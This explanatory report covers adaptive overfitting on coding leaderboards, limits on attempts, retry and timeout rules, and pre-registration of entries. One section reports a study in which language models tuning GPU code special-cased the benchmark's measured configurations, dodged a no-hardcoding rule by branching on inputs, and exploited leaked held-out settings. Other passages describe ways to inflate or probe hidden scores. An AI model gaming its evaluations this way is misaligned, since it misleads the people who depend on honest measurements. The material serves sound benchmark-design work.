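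The protection comes from the small number of updates. With a step of two points, the display can change about 50 times at most, however many submissions the entrant makes. The entrant learns only when those changes happened and what they were, which limits how closely an entry can adapt to the hidden problems. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n problems, the error in the Ladder's displayed best score is, with high probability, at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the board displays every score, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by less than a quarter. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), so the Ladder leaves some room for improvement.

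The bound is not much use at the size of a coding leaderboard. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng calculates that a step of 10 points needs 1,000 test cases and a step of one point needs a million. By the same rule, 200 problems would support a step of about 17 points, which is wider than the range of scores among serious contenders on most boards.

The Ladder can do better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt offer a version without a fixed step, which updates the displayed score only if a new submission beats the current best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. They also re-ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings differed from Kaggle's by only a few swaps in the top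 ten. Because that contest had already shown little overfitting, the second test shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

On the 200-problem board, one standard error of the difference is the 3.5 points calculated earlier for models that correlate at 0.5, but only about 1.5 points for near-copies that correlate at 0.9. Entrants would often get no credit for real improvements of a point or two. Zheng's attack can also exploit the automatic step. It starts from a list that is half "yes" and half "no" and swaps one of each at a time. Consecutive lists differ in only two answers, so the standard error of their difference is small enough that two corrected answers trigger an update.

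Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a more serious weakness with small test sets. They simulated 120 cases, about a third of which were used for the leaderboard, with 1,000 measurements that had no real connection to the outcome. Their attacker submitted one simple model per measurement and kept the measurement that caused the last jump in the displayed score. The attacker then tried adding each of the others, kept the one that caused the last jump, and repeated the process. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the Ladder leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where useless predictions score about 1. Its expected error on new cases was still close to 1.

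The attack works because each update shows the attacker that the latest change helped on the hidden cases, even if only by luck. Requiring a larger improvement before updating reduced the damage. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed LadderBoot, which makes small gains harder for an attacker to recognise by displaying an average over random resamples of the hidden cases instead of the actual score. The organiser has to add enough noise to hinder the attack while still giving honest entrants useful guidance. SWE-rebench's 57 problems from February 2026 are much closer in number to the 40 or so cases of Chaibub Neto and colleagues than to Blum and Hardt's 4,000.

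### More categories, more records

The Ladder is designed for a single score, and therefore one record to beat. Many boards also show separate results for different kinds of problem, and some let visitors choose how to weight them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) shows that this extra feedback can remove most of the Ladder's protection.

Suppose a board with contest problems and GitHub issues receives three entries in order. The first fails 10% of the contest problems and 90% of the issues, the second fails 40% of each, and the third fails 90% of the contest problems and 10% of the issues. With equal weights, the first entry has an error of 50% and the second beats it with 40%. For someone who cares only about issues, the third then sets a new record of 10%. Each entry is the best so far under some weighting, so a board that reports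 records under every weighting reveals something new about all three. A board that reports only equal-weight records would not report the third, because its error under those weights is 50%.

Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest such chain, in which each new entry wins by a fixed margin under some weighting. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. They find that, to keep every displayed record accurate to within a fixed error after k adaptive submissions, an organiser needs a number of hidden problems that grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the number of problems needed grows with √k, as it would if the board had to give an accurate score for every submission. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k and multiplies √k by ten.

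These worst-case results apply when users may combine the criteria with any weights they like. If a board shows only the record in each separate category, the number of categories must reach the order of k, rather than log k, before the √k growth begins. This exception doesn't cover a board that publishes each entry's results in every category, because anyone can then compute whatever weighting they want. The √k requirement remains even if the board hides the scores and names only the winner under each weighting.

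To test how much damage an attacker could do on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi used random routers like those described above. For each of four benchmarks, they picked two strong models with different weaknesses, generated thousands of random rules for choosing between them, and combined the promising rules by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. Under overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when it set a new record. Under category feedback, the attacker saw an entry's results in every category, unless an earlier entry had been at least as good in all of them and better in at least one. They then scored everything on held-out questions not used in the attack.

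| Benchmark | Submissions | Gap, category feedback | Gap, overall feedback | False winners, category feedback | False winners, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

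The gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best score on the reused questions and the best score on the held-out ones. In 90% of the 250 trials, the gap stayed below the value in the table. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. HELM is a family of general language-model benchmarks begun at Stanford.

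The LiveBench row is the most relevant to coding leaderboards because the attack ran on only 204 reused questions. It also needs the most careful reading, because a score on so few questions has a standard error of roughly three points, so part of both gaps is noise. Under overall feedback, an average of only 2.3 of about 2,000 random routers set a record, which left the attacker very little to combine. Category feedback gave it 529. The fairest measure of what the extra detail adds is the difference between the two gaps, which is 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 3.9. The high rate of false winners under both kinds of feedback is partly due to the starting point, since one of the two models in the router already ranked first on the full benchmark and needed only a small increase in score.

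Leaderboards can reduce false winners by releasing feedback only when a score improves by a minimum margin, as in the original Ladder. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin reduced the rate of false winners to 67% with category feedback and 8% with overall feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but began to hide real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Nobody builds a coding agent from thousands of random routers, and an entrant who can submit only once a day would need more than five years to make 2,048 submissions. Real models might also differ in too few ways to produce long chains of records.

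### Why Kaggle contests show so little overfitting

The evidence from real contests is more reassuring than the theory. A 2019 meta-analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues found little sign of severe overfitting, according to Allouah and Duchi's summary. The study was possible because Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, on which entrants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking after the deadline. If entrants had fitted their models to the public part, their private scores would be much worse than their public scores.

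Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, looked at the same gap with more recent data. On average, public and private scores differed by 5–10% of the range of public scores in the contest. This figure counts differences in both directions and includes ordinary noise, so it doesn't directly measure overfitting. The largest gaps they describe also have other causes. One contest on brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and hardly any model did better than guessing. In the M5 contest, which asked for forecasts of Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June as in earlier years, but they didn't in 2016, and some teams that hadn't scaled up their forecasts moved up by thousands of places. The teams that had done so were tuning to the public score, but they did worse on the private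 data because it came from a different month. A coding leaderboard could show similar gaps if one month's problems differ from the next.

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers behave as if the Ladder were in place, reacting only when a new version clearly beats their previous best. If so, they learn little from the other scores. Allouah and Duchi object that this explanation only works if developers watch a single score. A developer who looks at six categories will see a clear improvement in one of them much more often.

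Earlier research offers three other explanations. First, the models in a contest tend to resemble one another, so trying another one adds little chance of a lucky score. This fits the photo-quality contest, where the leading submissions failed on much the same cases. Second, real developers may use feedback in more orderly ways than the worst-case attacker assumed in the theory. Third, some problems are harder to overfit, especially those with many possible answers, because a guess is rarely right and a score reveals less. This last effect is stronger for programs than for almost any other kind of answer, but routing between two models removes it by reducing each problem to a choice between two options.

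The Kaggle competitions in the meta-analysis limited how often teams could submit and awarded prizes by the private ranking, which gave teams a strong reason to avoid overfitting to the public part of the test set. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that an unrestricted leaderboard would be safe. On a live coding leaderboard, entrants usually compete for the public score itself, the test set may contain only a few dozen problems, and entrants can use a language model to tune their submissions around the clock.

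### When a language model does the tuning

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) studied that last situation. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for graphics chips on 22 tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model received the current best program with detailed results and proposed a new version. The new version replaced the old one if it scored higher. The score measured the speed of correct programs on a few fixed configurations, such as particular input sizes. After the last round, Gallego scored the winning program once on a configuration the search had never used.

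The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these, or 30%, did not carry the improvement over to the new configuration. Nine had been tuned specifically for the measured configurations. One program by Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the new one. All the measured configurations used polynomials of degree 2, and the program contained a special fast path for that degree, which the model had described as "the benchmark case". Two more programs gave wrong results on the new configuration, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data. The last two failures were harmless because the chip was already running close to its limit and no program could have gone much faster.

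The models exploited the benchmark without being told to, because the loop rewarded only speed on the measured cases. A written rule didn't prevent this. The instructions for the degree-2 task prohibited hardcoding configuration values, and the winning program complied by reading the degree at runtime and then branching on it.

Some programs passed the final check because the descriptions of three tasks had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, that code disappeared. On one of those tasks, GPT-5.5's program was 2.3 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration before the removal and a third slower afterward.

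The paper also includes a proof that an entrant can inflate a score without seeing any numbers, if the entrant can ask which of any two programs scores higher and the programs can recognise which test case they are running on. After k answers on N test cases, the measured score can exceed the true one by an amount on the order of √(k/N). There is also an upper bound of the same order. After ten answers on 200 pass/fail problems, it guarantees only that the final measured score is within about 16 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. A leaderboard that compares each entry only with the current record reveals less than the proof assumes, but the result still shows that replacing scores with "better" or "worse" is not enough by itself to prevent inflated scores.

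The 30% figure shouldn't be applied to coding leaderboards. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once, on a single type of chip, and the search saw detailed results for only a handful of configurations. A coding agent has to handle hundreds of different problems whose text its developer hasn't read, so a special case for any one of them would be harder to find and would add less to the score. The study is better evidence of how quickly ordinary models can find these shortcuts, which took them only about ten rounds. An entrant who has a model improve an agent's prompt and tools against a live score is running the same kind of loop.

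### What the remedies cost

An organiser can give out fewer scores, make each score less informative, or change the problems so that old scores stop being useful. The table compares the usual rules. Any percentage in it is the score that the two-model router described earlier would reach on the same 200 problems. The router's true solve rate is 60%.

| Rule | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
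| One scoring run per set of problems | Complete within that set: 60% | A faulty setup can spoil the only run, and entrants get no feedback |
| Two runs a month | 66% after a year | Slow feedback |
| One run a day | 74% after a year | Little cost to entrants, but the organiser has to score many runs |
| Public and private problems | The public score inflates, but the final ranking doesn't | Fewer problems for each score; the private part serves properly only once |
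| Coarser scores, or the Ladder | Good against simple attacks, weak on small sets | Hides real gains of a few points |
| Scores delayed until the problems retire | As strong as a single run against adaptation | No feedback while the set is in use |
| New problems | Earlier scores lose their value | A steady supply of problems, and scores that are harder to compare over time |

The strictest rule allows only one scoring run. TREC, an evaluation of search systems, works this way, with one round of submissions each year on new queries. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, who helped run one of its tracks, call this the "gold standard" for avoiding reuse of test data in *MS MARCO* (2021).

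The MS MARCO leaderboards for search systems allow each group two runs a month, of which at most one may be a minor variation, such as a different random seed. The organisers publish every submission, so anyone can see which groups are improving their scores through repeated trials. Every run also includes 45 private queries that don't count towards the public score. When the organisers checked the document leaderboard, the three busiest institutions had submitted 12, 11 and 7 runs, but the top run came from an institution with only two. On the private queries, that run ranked between third and sixth on average, depending on the measure. It is therefore unlikely to have come first only through overfitting, although 45 queries are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

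A quota for each team doesn't stop teams from learning from one another. Craswell and colleagues point out that if teams share code and ideas and keep those that score well, the whole field can slowly overfit to one set of queries. The relevant count is then the total number of scores that all teams have received.

Daily quotas are much weaker than monthly ones. The 2019 ARIEL challenge, in which more than 120 teams corrected simulated observations of distant planets for spots on their stars, allowed one submission every 24 hours from April to August. A team that submitted every day could collect around a hundred scores or more, all on the full test set that also decided the winners. Nikolaou, Waldmann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the 1st ARIEL Machine Learning Challenge* that the quota had reduced overfitting, but that they should also have kept part of the test set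 out of the live score. They warned readers not to put much weight on small differences, and the top two teams scored 9,813 and 9,812 points out of 10,000.

Holding back part of the test set, as Kaggle does, lets entrants get frequent feedback without affecting the final result. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the attack gained nothing on the labels outside the live score. However, splitting the test set makes each score less precise. If an organiser divides 200 problems equally, the standard error of each score at a 60% pass rate rises from 3.5 points to 4.9. The method also suits a contest with a deadline better than a permanent leaderboard, because entrants can start adapting to the private problems once the organiser publishes the scores on them.

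Reducing the detail in the scores has the weakest record. On a 200-problem board, rounding interferes with the majority-vote attack only if it is coarser than about 7 points. Showing only ranks can also fail. Zheng describes how an entrant with two accounts can eventually get every answer right by changing one yes/no answer at a time and checking which account is ahead. The Ladder avoids both problems when each entrant has only one account, but it needs a large step with small test sets, so most honest entrants would see their displayed scores hardly move. Delaying scores until the problems are out of use is simpler and prevents anyone from adapting to the results, although an entrant with several runs could still benefit from the luckiest one.

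A hidden set of problems eventually becomes a less reliable test if it stays in use, because repeated scores reveal information about it. The ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract visual puzzles, is the standard example of this risk. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, but the number of scores alone doesn't show that it happened, because the scores were spread over many entrants and the answers were much harder to guess than yes or no.

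Cioppa and colleagues recommend keeping problems fully private at first, then using them in a contest, and finally releasing them as public training data, while new private problems replace them. This is expensive in their field because experts have to label satellite images by hand. Live coding leaderboards already collect new problems to guard against contamination, so they get this protection at little extra cost. If the 200 problems change every month and each entrant has two runs a month, the router can gain only about 1.5 points before it has to start again.

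The size of each new batch then becomes the main constraint. Splitting a month's 57 problems into public and private halves would leave fewer than 30 in each, giving scores a standard error of about 9 points. A board of that size would do better to score each entry once on the whole batch, publish the results together, and let entrants practise on earlier months' problems.

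## Setting the number of attempts per problem

A verdict on a single problem reveals more about that problem than a score for the whole set does, and an entrant with attempts left can act on it immediately. Extra attempts therefore give a model more chances to produce a correct program and give the entrant some information about why earlier programs failed.

### What an entrant learns from a verdict

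The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) uses a typical set of verdicts. Its *Judging Notes* define "Wrong Answer" as incorrect or badly formatted output, "Time Limit Exceeded" as running too long on at least one test, and "Runtime Error" as a crash. Each verdict suggests a different repair. A program that is too slow may rest on a sound idea and need a faster algorithm, whereas a wrong answer may mean the idea is mistaken. Some contests also give partial points for subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem, so entrants can see how far an approach works.

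A verdict normally doesn't show the entrant which input caused the failure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that the reported failure type depends on the first failed test, so the program may have other faults.

After a rejection, a system can repair its program or replace it with another it has already written. Replacement requires only a yes or no from the judge. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a system built for a 2024 contest, worked mostly this way. As El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, it wrote thousands of programs, submitted the most promising and moved on once it had solved a subtask. If a harder subtask included all the cases of a solved one, it discarded any candidate whose outputs on those cases differed from the accepted program's.

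Repair means showing the model its failed programs and their results. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, an Nvidia method that does this in rounds. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that differ from one another. In the next round, the model receives the best score so far on each subtask and several earlier programs with their scores. It then chooses a subtask that still lacks points and writes new programs for it.

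An entrant can also write a program just to extract information about the hidden tests. For example, the program could crash if the first input contains more than 500 numbers and print nonsense otherwise. The verdict shows which happened, and ten such attempts are enough to find the exact size of an input with up to 1,000 numbers. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, treats building solutions from such information as cheating. Its 2026 rules define such a solution as one that would pass significantly fewer tests if the organisers replaced the test data with an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed. A leaderboard could check suspicious programs by running them on a replacement set.

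### How the limit can reverse a ranking

In the earlier example, three attempts per problem were enough to move Cedar from last place to first without feedback. Two invented models with a sharper contrast show how few attempts can change a ranking. Model A always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt.

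| Attempts allowed per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 50% | 94% |

Allowing a second attempt changes the order of the ranking, so an organiser who sets the limit also decides whether the ranking serves people who can test several programs or people who have to use the first one they get.

Two of Nvidia's models show a similar reversal on the six problems of IOI 2025, which are worth 600 points in total. With one sample per problem, the larger model scored 304 and the smaller one 291. After the first ten submissions per problem, the smaller one led 361 to 344. After 50, the larger one led 502 to 468. The later scores are averages of only five runs, so the smaller model's brief lead could be partly noise. The larger model's much bigger gain between 10 and 50 submissions, from 344 to 502, is harder to attribute to chance.

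### Attempt rules in programming contests

Human contests have used several ways of limiting retries, and CodeElo adapted one of them for language models.

| Contest | Limit per problem | Cost of a failed attempt | Feedback during the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC | No stated cap | 20 penalty minutes, if the team later solves the problem | Accepted, or the type of failure |
| IOI | 50, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes | None | Score on each subtask, plus the number and failure type of one failed test |
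| Codeforces | No fixed cap | Usually 50 points, if a later attempt succeeds | Provisional verdict on some of the tests |
| CodeElo | Eight | Penalty points as on Codeforces | None in the standard prompt |

The ICPC penalty only affects the order of teams that solved the same number of problems, because teams rank first by problems solved and then by total time. Model B's 94% would beat model A's 50% however many of its submissions were rejected. Human teams are restrained by having three people share one computer for five hours, but that matters much less for a system that can write hundreds of programs at the same time.

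IOI contestants lose no points for a failed submission, and the scoring encourages them to submit partial solutions. A program's score on a subtask is normally its worst result on any test in that subtask. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask across all submissions. Someone whose first program scores 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and whose second scores 0 and 40, receives 70.

Codeforces, a website that holds regular contests, runs programs only on "pretests" during a round. Passing them earns provisional points, and the full tests run after the round, according to a guide to the site by the user djm03178. A contestant can also lock a problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then earn points by finding inputs that break other people's programs. Failing the first pretest usually carries no penalty, which spares contestants who left in a debugging line. MikeMirzayanov,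 the site's founder, notes that organisers may change these defaults for individual rounds.

CodeElo copies Codeforces' deductions but drops the time penalty, since models answer much faster than people. Quan and colleagues argue that scoring with deductions is better than plain pass@k, which ignores how many failures came first. Their standard prompt contains only the problem, so the eight attempts appear to be fresh tries rather than repairs of earlier ones. *LiveOIBench* is more lenient. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) drew eight programs per problem and kept the highest-scoring one, without any deduction. This is still stricter than the IOI rule in one respect, because it doesn't combine the best subtask scores from different programs.

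### What AI systems have achieved with retries

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that its first answer was correct on 11 of them and that the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under a strict single-attempt rule, it would have solved 11, the same number that the best human team solved with retries allowed. The eight failed submissions would have added at most 160 penalty minutes under ICPC rules.

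The system could compile and test programs in an isolated sandbox but had no internet access. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The system could therefore usually recognise a correct program before the judge confirmed it.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* solved 10 of the same 12 problems, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that eight of the ten took no more than 100 submissions each. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would add 33 hours of penalty time in a five-hour contest, but it would still count as solved. A table that listed only the number of problems solved would not show this difference from OpenAI's run.

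Earlier IOI results show how much the cap used to matter. In 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the 50 at random would have produced about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system had generated enough good programs to win gold, but its selection method didn't pick enough of them for the 50 submissions. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission cap, using a much simpler rule to choose from about 1,000 programs per problem.

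Nvidia's 2026 work combines selection with judge feedback. With GenCorrect, both models passed the IOI 2025 gold threshold of 438 within 50 submissions per problem. Ficek and colleagues then prepared a version of the larger model for IOI 2026 and ran it during the contest, under the same time limits, submission limits and internet ban as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the top human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and IOI did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 graphics processors, so its resources were not equal to the contestants'.

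### How much of the gain depends on the judge's feedback

Only part of the smaller model's rise from 291 to 468 points can be due to feedback. It reached 361 after the first ten submissions, before it received any feedback, so about 40% of the gain came from writing 200 programs, choosing ten and keeping the best result on each subtask. The rest came in the four later rounds, which added feedback but also 40 more submissions per problem and hundreds of new programs.

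Ficek and colleagues also had the judge score 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best results. Without feedback or repair, this produced 461 points, close to GenCorrect's 468. With the larger model, the independent programs scored slightly higher, 505 points to 502. Feedback therefore seems to have reduced the number of submissions needed more than it raised the best achievable score. But the paper has no run with 50 well-chosen submissions and no feedback, so it doesn't show how many of the 108 points depended on the judge's information.

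Better selection alone can raise a score considerably. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask of IOI 2025. Random selection under the 50-submission cap scored 300 points, while their own method scored 447. Their method grouped programs that gave the same outputs on generated tests, then had the model compare representatives of the groups in a tournament. It used the judge's scores only to stop working on a subtask once it was solved.

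Deng and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison. They had gpt-oss-120b revise already judged programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contests, up to eight times each, starting from the same set of programs in all three conditions. In the first, the model saw only its previous code. In the second, it also received the judge's verdict and subtask score. In the third, it received a verdict and diagnosis from Arbiter, a separate model they had trained to find bugs by running its own tests. Arbiter never saw the hidden tests.

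| Average points out of 100 | Silver problems | Gold problems | Platinum and Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| No feedback, eight submissions | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Judge feedback, eight submissions | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Private checking, one submission | 93.3 | 85.0 | 32.8 |
| Private checking, eight submissions | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

The second and third rows use the same number of submissions, so the difference between them is the value of the judge's feedback. Feedback added 4 to 7 points, or between a fifth and a third of the total improvement over the starting programs. With a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its share ranged from 10% to 40%. Most of the improvement came from revising the code and having the judge pick the best of eight versions.

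The fourth row is the most relevant to a single-attempt leaderboard. With private checking and one submission, gpt-oss-120b came within 3 points of its score with judge feedback and eight submissions. The comparison somewhat favors private checking, because Arbiter uses computing power that the judge-feedback condition didn't. Every condition kept any starting program that the judge had already given full marks.

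The same trade-off appeared at IOI 2026. Under the cap of 50, a system can use each submission to enter a finished answer or to get feedback from the judge. Deng and colleagues tried ten starting programs per problem, each with up to five judged versions, and reached an expected 334.6 points. The expected score was 385.5 with 50 starting programs for each part of a problem, revised on Arbiter's advice before submission. Only the second approach passed the gold threshold of 361.1. Some of the difference must come from having more starting programs, but a system that uses submissions to get feedback has fewer left for new programs.

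The level of detail in the feedback may matter too. On ICPC 2025, where each problem is either solved or not, GenCorrect raised Nvidia's smaller model only from 8.6 problems to 9.4, and the larger from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that yes/no verdicts help less than IOI's subtask scores. That is plausible, but both models already solved about nine of the 12 problems without GenCorrect, so the remaining ones may have been too hard.

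### One attempt or several

The best argument for a single attempt is that it rewards a model for identifying a correct program before submitting it. Outside a contest, programmers have no hidden judge to reject faulty programs without penalty until one is correct. A model that submits eight programs, seven of them wrong, relies on the judge for the hardest part of the checking, which it would have to do itself if it had only one attempt.

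This is reasonable to ask of current models. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to assess programs for the harder USACO problems without running any code. It classified 91% of the programs correctly, and for 92% of the faulty ones it produced an input that made the program fail. But it wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct programs, so a leaderboard can still usefully measure this skill.

A single attempt per problem also prevents entrants from probing hidden tests or adapting a program to them, because they see the verdict only after using their one submission. But an entrant who may rerun the whole set gets more than one attempt at each problem, as with Cedar's repeated runs, described earlier.

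One fair objection to a strict limit is METR's observation that developers usually revise after feedback. Programmers run their code, read the error messages and try again, and a model that does this well is more useful than its first attempt shows. A strict limit can also make a model fail a problem over a trivial slip, such as a missing line break.

But programmers can do most of their revising without the hidden tests. They use a compiler, existing tests, new tests they write, and comments from colleagues that explain what is wrong. A contest judge's bare "wrong answer" isn't much like any of these. The objection is therefore a strong reason to let models run and revise code before they submit, but a weaker reason to let them submit repeatedly.

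### Rules between one attempt and many

One such compromise is unlimited private testing followed by one final attempt. The organiser provides a compiler, the published examples and a sandbox without internet access, and the model may write and run whatever tests it likes. SWE-rebench already works this way within each run. Private testing can improve results considerably. When El-Kishky and colleagues had o1-ioi discard programs that failed the published examples, its Codeforces rating rose from 1807 to 2092. This rule seems the best default for a live leaderboard, since it permits ordinary debugging and reveals nothing about the hidden tests. But it doesn't limit how many programs a model writes in private, so entrants with more computing power keep that advantage.

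Organisers can also allow several attempts but deduct points for failures. The deduction has to be large to change the ranking. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example have eight attempts, and each failure before a success loses them a fixed share of the problem's value, with a minimum score of zero. B would still average 77% of the points with a deduction of a tenth and 56% with a quarter. It would fall just below A's 50% only with a deduction of about a third. Deducting a fixed number of points instead would barely discourage guessing on the hardest problems, because fifty points is a fifth of the value of a 250-point problem but only a fiftieth of a 2,500-point one.

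A leaderboard can give models several attempts without revealing any results between attempts by having the entrant submit a fixed number of programs together and returning the verdicts later. The entrant still benefits from having the judge pick the best program, which accounted for much of the improvement in the USACO experiment. The leaderboard should label the score as pass@k, since that is what this method measures.

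A leaderboard can also publish both results. OpenAI's ICPC run would appear as 11 problems solved on the first attempt and 12 within nine attempts. Model A would appear as 50% on the first attempt and 50% within eight, and model B as 30% and 94%. Readers could then choose the figure that matches their own use. The organiser must still choose which figure sets the rank, and that choice affects how entrants behave. If the eight-attempt score sets the rank, an entrant may use its first attempt as a probe, and its first-attempt score will then understate the model's ability. Ranking by the first attempt avoids this because it gives entrants a reason to make that attempt their best.

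### Timeouts and infrastructure failures

Every attempt limit needs a rule for runs that end without a proper verdict, and the rule should distinguish failures of the entry from failures of the organiser's equipment. The Universal Cup, a series of team contests, has a separate verdict, "Judgement Failed", for a broken judge. Teams must not resubmit after receiving it, and the organisers deal with the problem. A leaderboard can also handle such failures itself by rerunning the same program, which doesn't use up an attempt or give the model a chance to write a better program.

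A failure while the model is still working is harder to handle, because a new run produces a new program. In their tests on SWE-bench Verified, El-Kishky and colleagues did not penalise system failures such as frozen containers, and repeated those runs until they had a valid attempt. Repeating runs is fair if the failures are unrelated to the quality of the answer, but a container can also freeze because the model started a program that never ends. Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and the organiser mistakes a tenth of its failures for system faults and repeats those runs until they produce a verdict. The score rises from 50% to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.1), or 52.6%.

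Timeouts are especially likely to depend on the model. While training Arbiter, Deng and colleagues discarded runs that took longer than half an hour. In one test, the share of runs discarded rose from 13.6% to 26.6% within 50 training steps as the model's answers grew longer. A leaderboard that excluded such runs would favour slow models, probably on the problems that were hardest for them. If a model uses up its published allowance of time, text or turns, the attempt should count as a failure. If the provider's service is unavailable, the organiser can repeat the run, up to a number of times announced in advance.

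Programs that finish close to the time limit may pass on one run and fail on the next. Radewoosh, a Codeforces competitor, describes complaints about a program that apparently timed out in the final tests and was then run again. IOI reserves the right to re-evaluate such submissions and uses the latest result, even if it is lower. It also sets generous time limits, for example twice what the expected solution needs, so that fewer programs finish close to them.

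Rerunning only the failures biases results towards passing. A program that finishes in time on half of its runs would pass 87.5% of the time if the judge allowed up to two reruns after a timeout. If the judge instead runs every borderline program three times, including those that passed at first, and takes the majority result, the pass rate stays at 50%. The organiser should define "borderline" before the contest, for instance as within 10% of the time limit on either side, and publish how many runs it repeated for each entry and why.

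## Registering and freezing entries before the problems are seen

A company can obey a one-attempt rule and still improve its rank by choosing which results to show. It can have five models scored once each and publish only the best, withdraw its only model after a bad score, or replace a model halfway through the scoring. Organisers can prevent this only by settling the entries and scoring rules in advance. Freezing an entry means that nobody can change it before the organiser scores it. Pre-registration is a public, dated declaration of the entries and the scoring rules, made before anyone knows a result.

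### The procedure

| Step | What the organiser does | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | Publishes the scoring formula, budgets, retry rules and method of choosing problems | Picking a formula that favours one entrant once the scores are in |
| 2. Registration | Checks who is behind each entry and publishes the list | Entering one model under several names, or hiding entries that fail |
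| 3. Freeze | Takes a copy of each entry, or a commitment to a version | Tuning an entry to the problems, or swapping it during scoring |
| 4. Problems | Seals a finished set, or starts collecting a new one | Training on the problems, or changing the set to suit an entrant |
| 5. Scoring | Runs every entry in one short window with the same software | Learning from earlier results, or from problems already sent out |
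| 6. Results | Publishes a score for every registered entry | Withdrawing bad scores |
| 7. Release | Publishes the problems, tests and logs | Covering up scoring errors, or reusing exposed problems |

The rules also have to settle details such as timeouts in advance, because people argue differently about them once they know whom they help. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, suggest publishing a "contest syllabus" that states the format of questions and answers, the limits on time, text and tool calls, what counts as a frozen entry, and how the organisers will combine scores. They would also put every open-weight entry through a dry run that checks only the format. A coding leaderboard could do this for all entries, using last month's problems. That would remove most of the risk that a faulty setup wastes an entrant's only scoring run.

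"Entry" also needs a definition. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, the rules of a contest that Stanford's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group ran from September to November 2026, has a good one. It treats a model, its harness, the harness version and the reasoning effort as one configuration, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two entries.

The problems can be written before or after the freeze. A committee that seals a finished set before the freeze has time to test every problem, but a member or a careless upload can leak the set. Using problems written after the freeze avoids this risk, but the organiser can't check their quality early and entrants wait longer for their results. The organiser also has to publish the selection rule beforehand, including the projects, dates and filters. Otherwise it would be easy to drop the problems that a favoured entrant failed.

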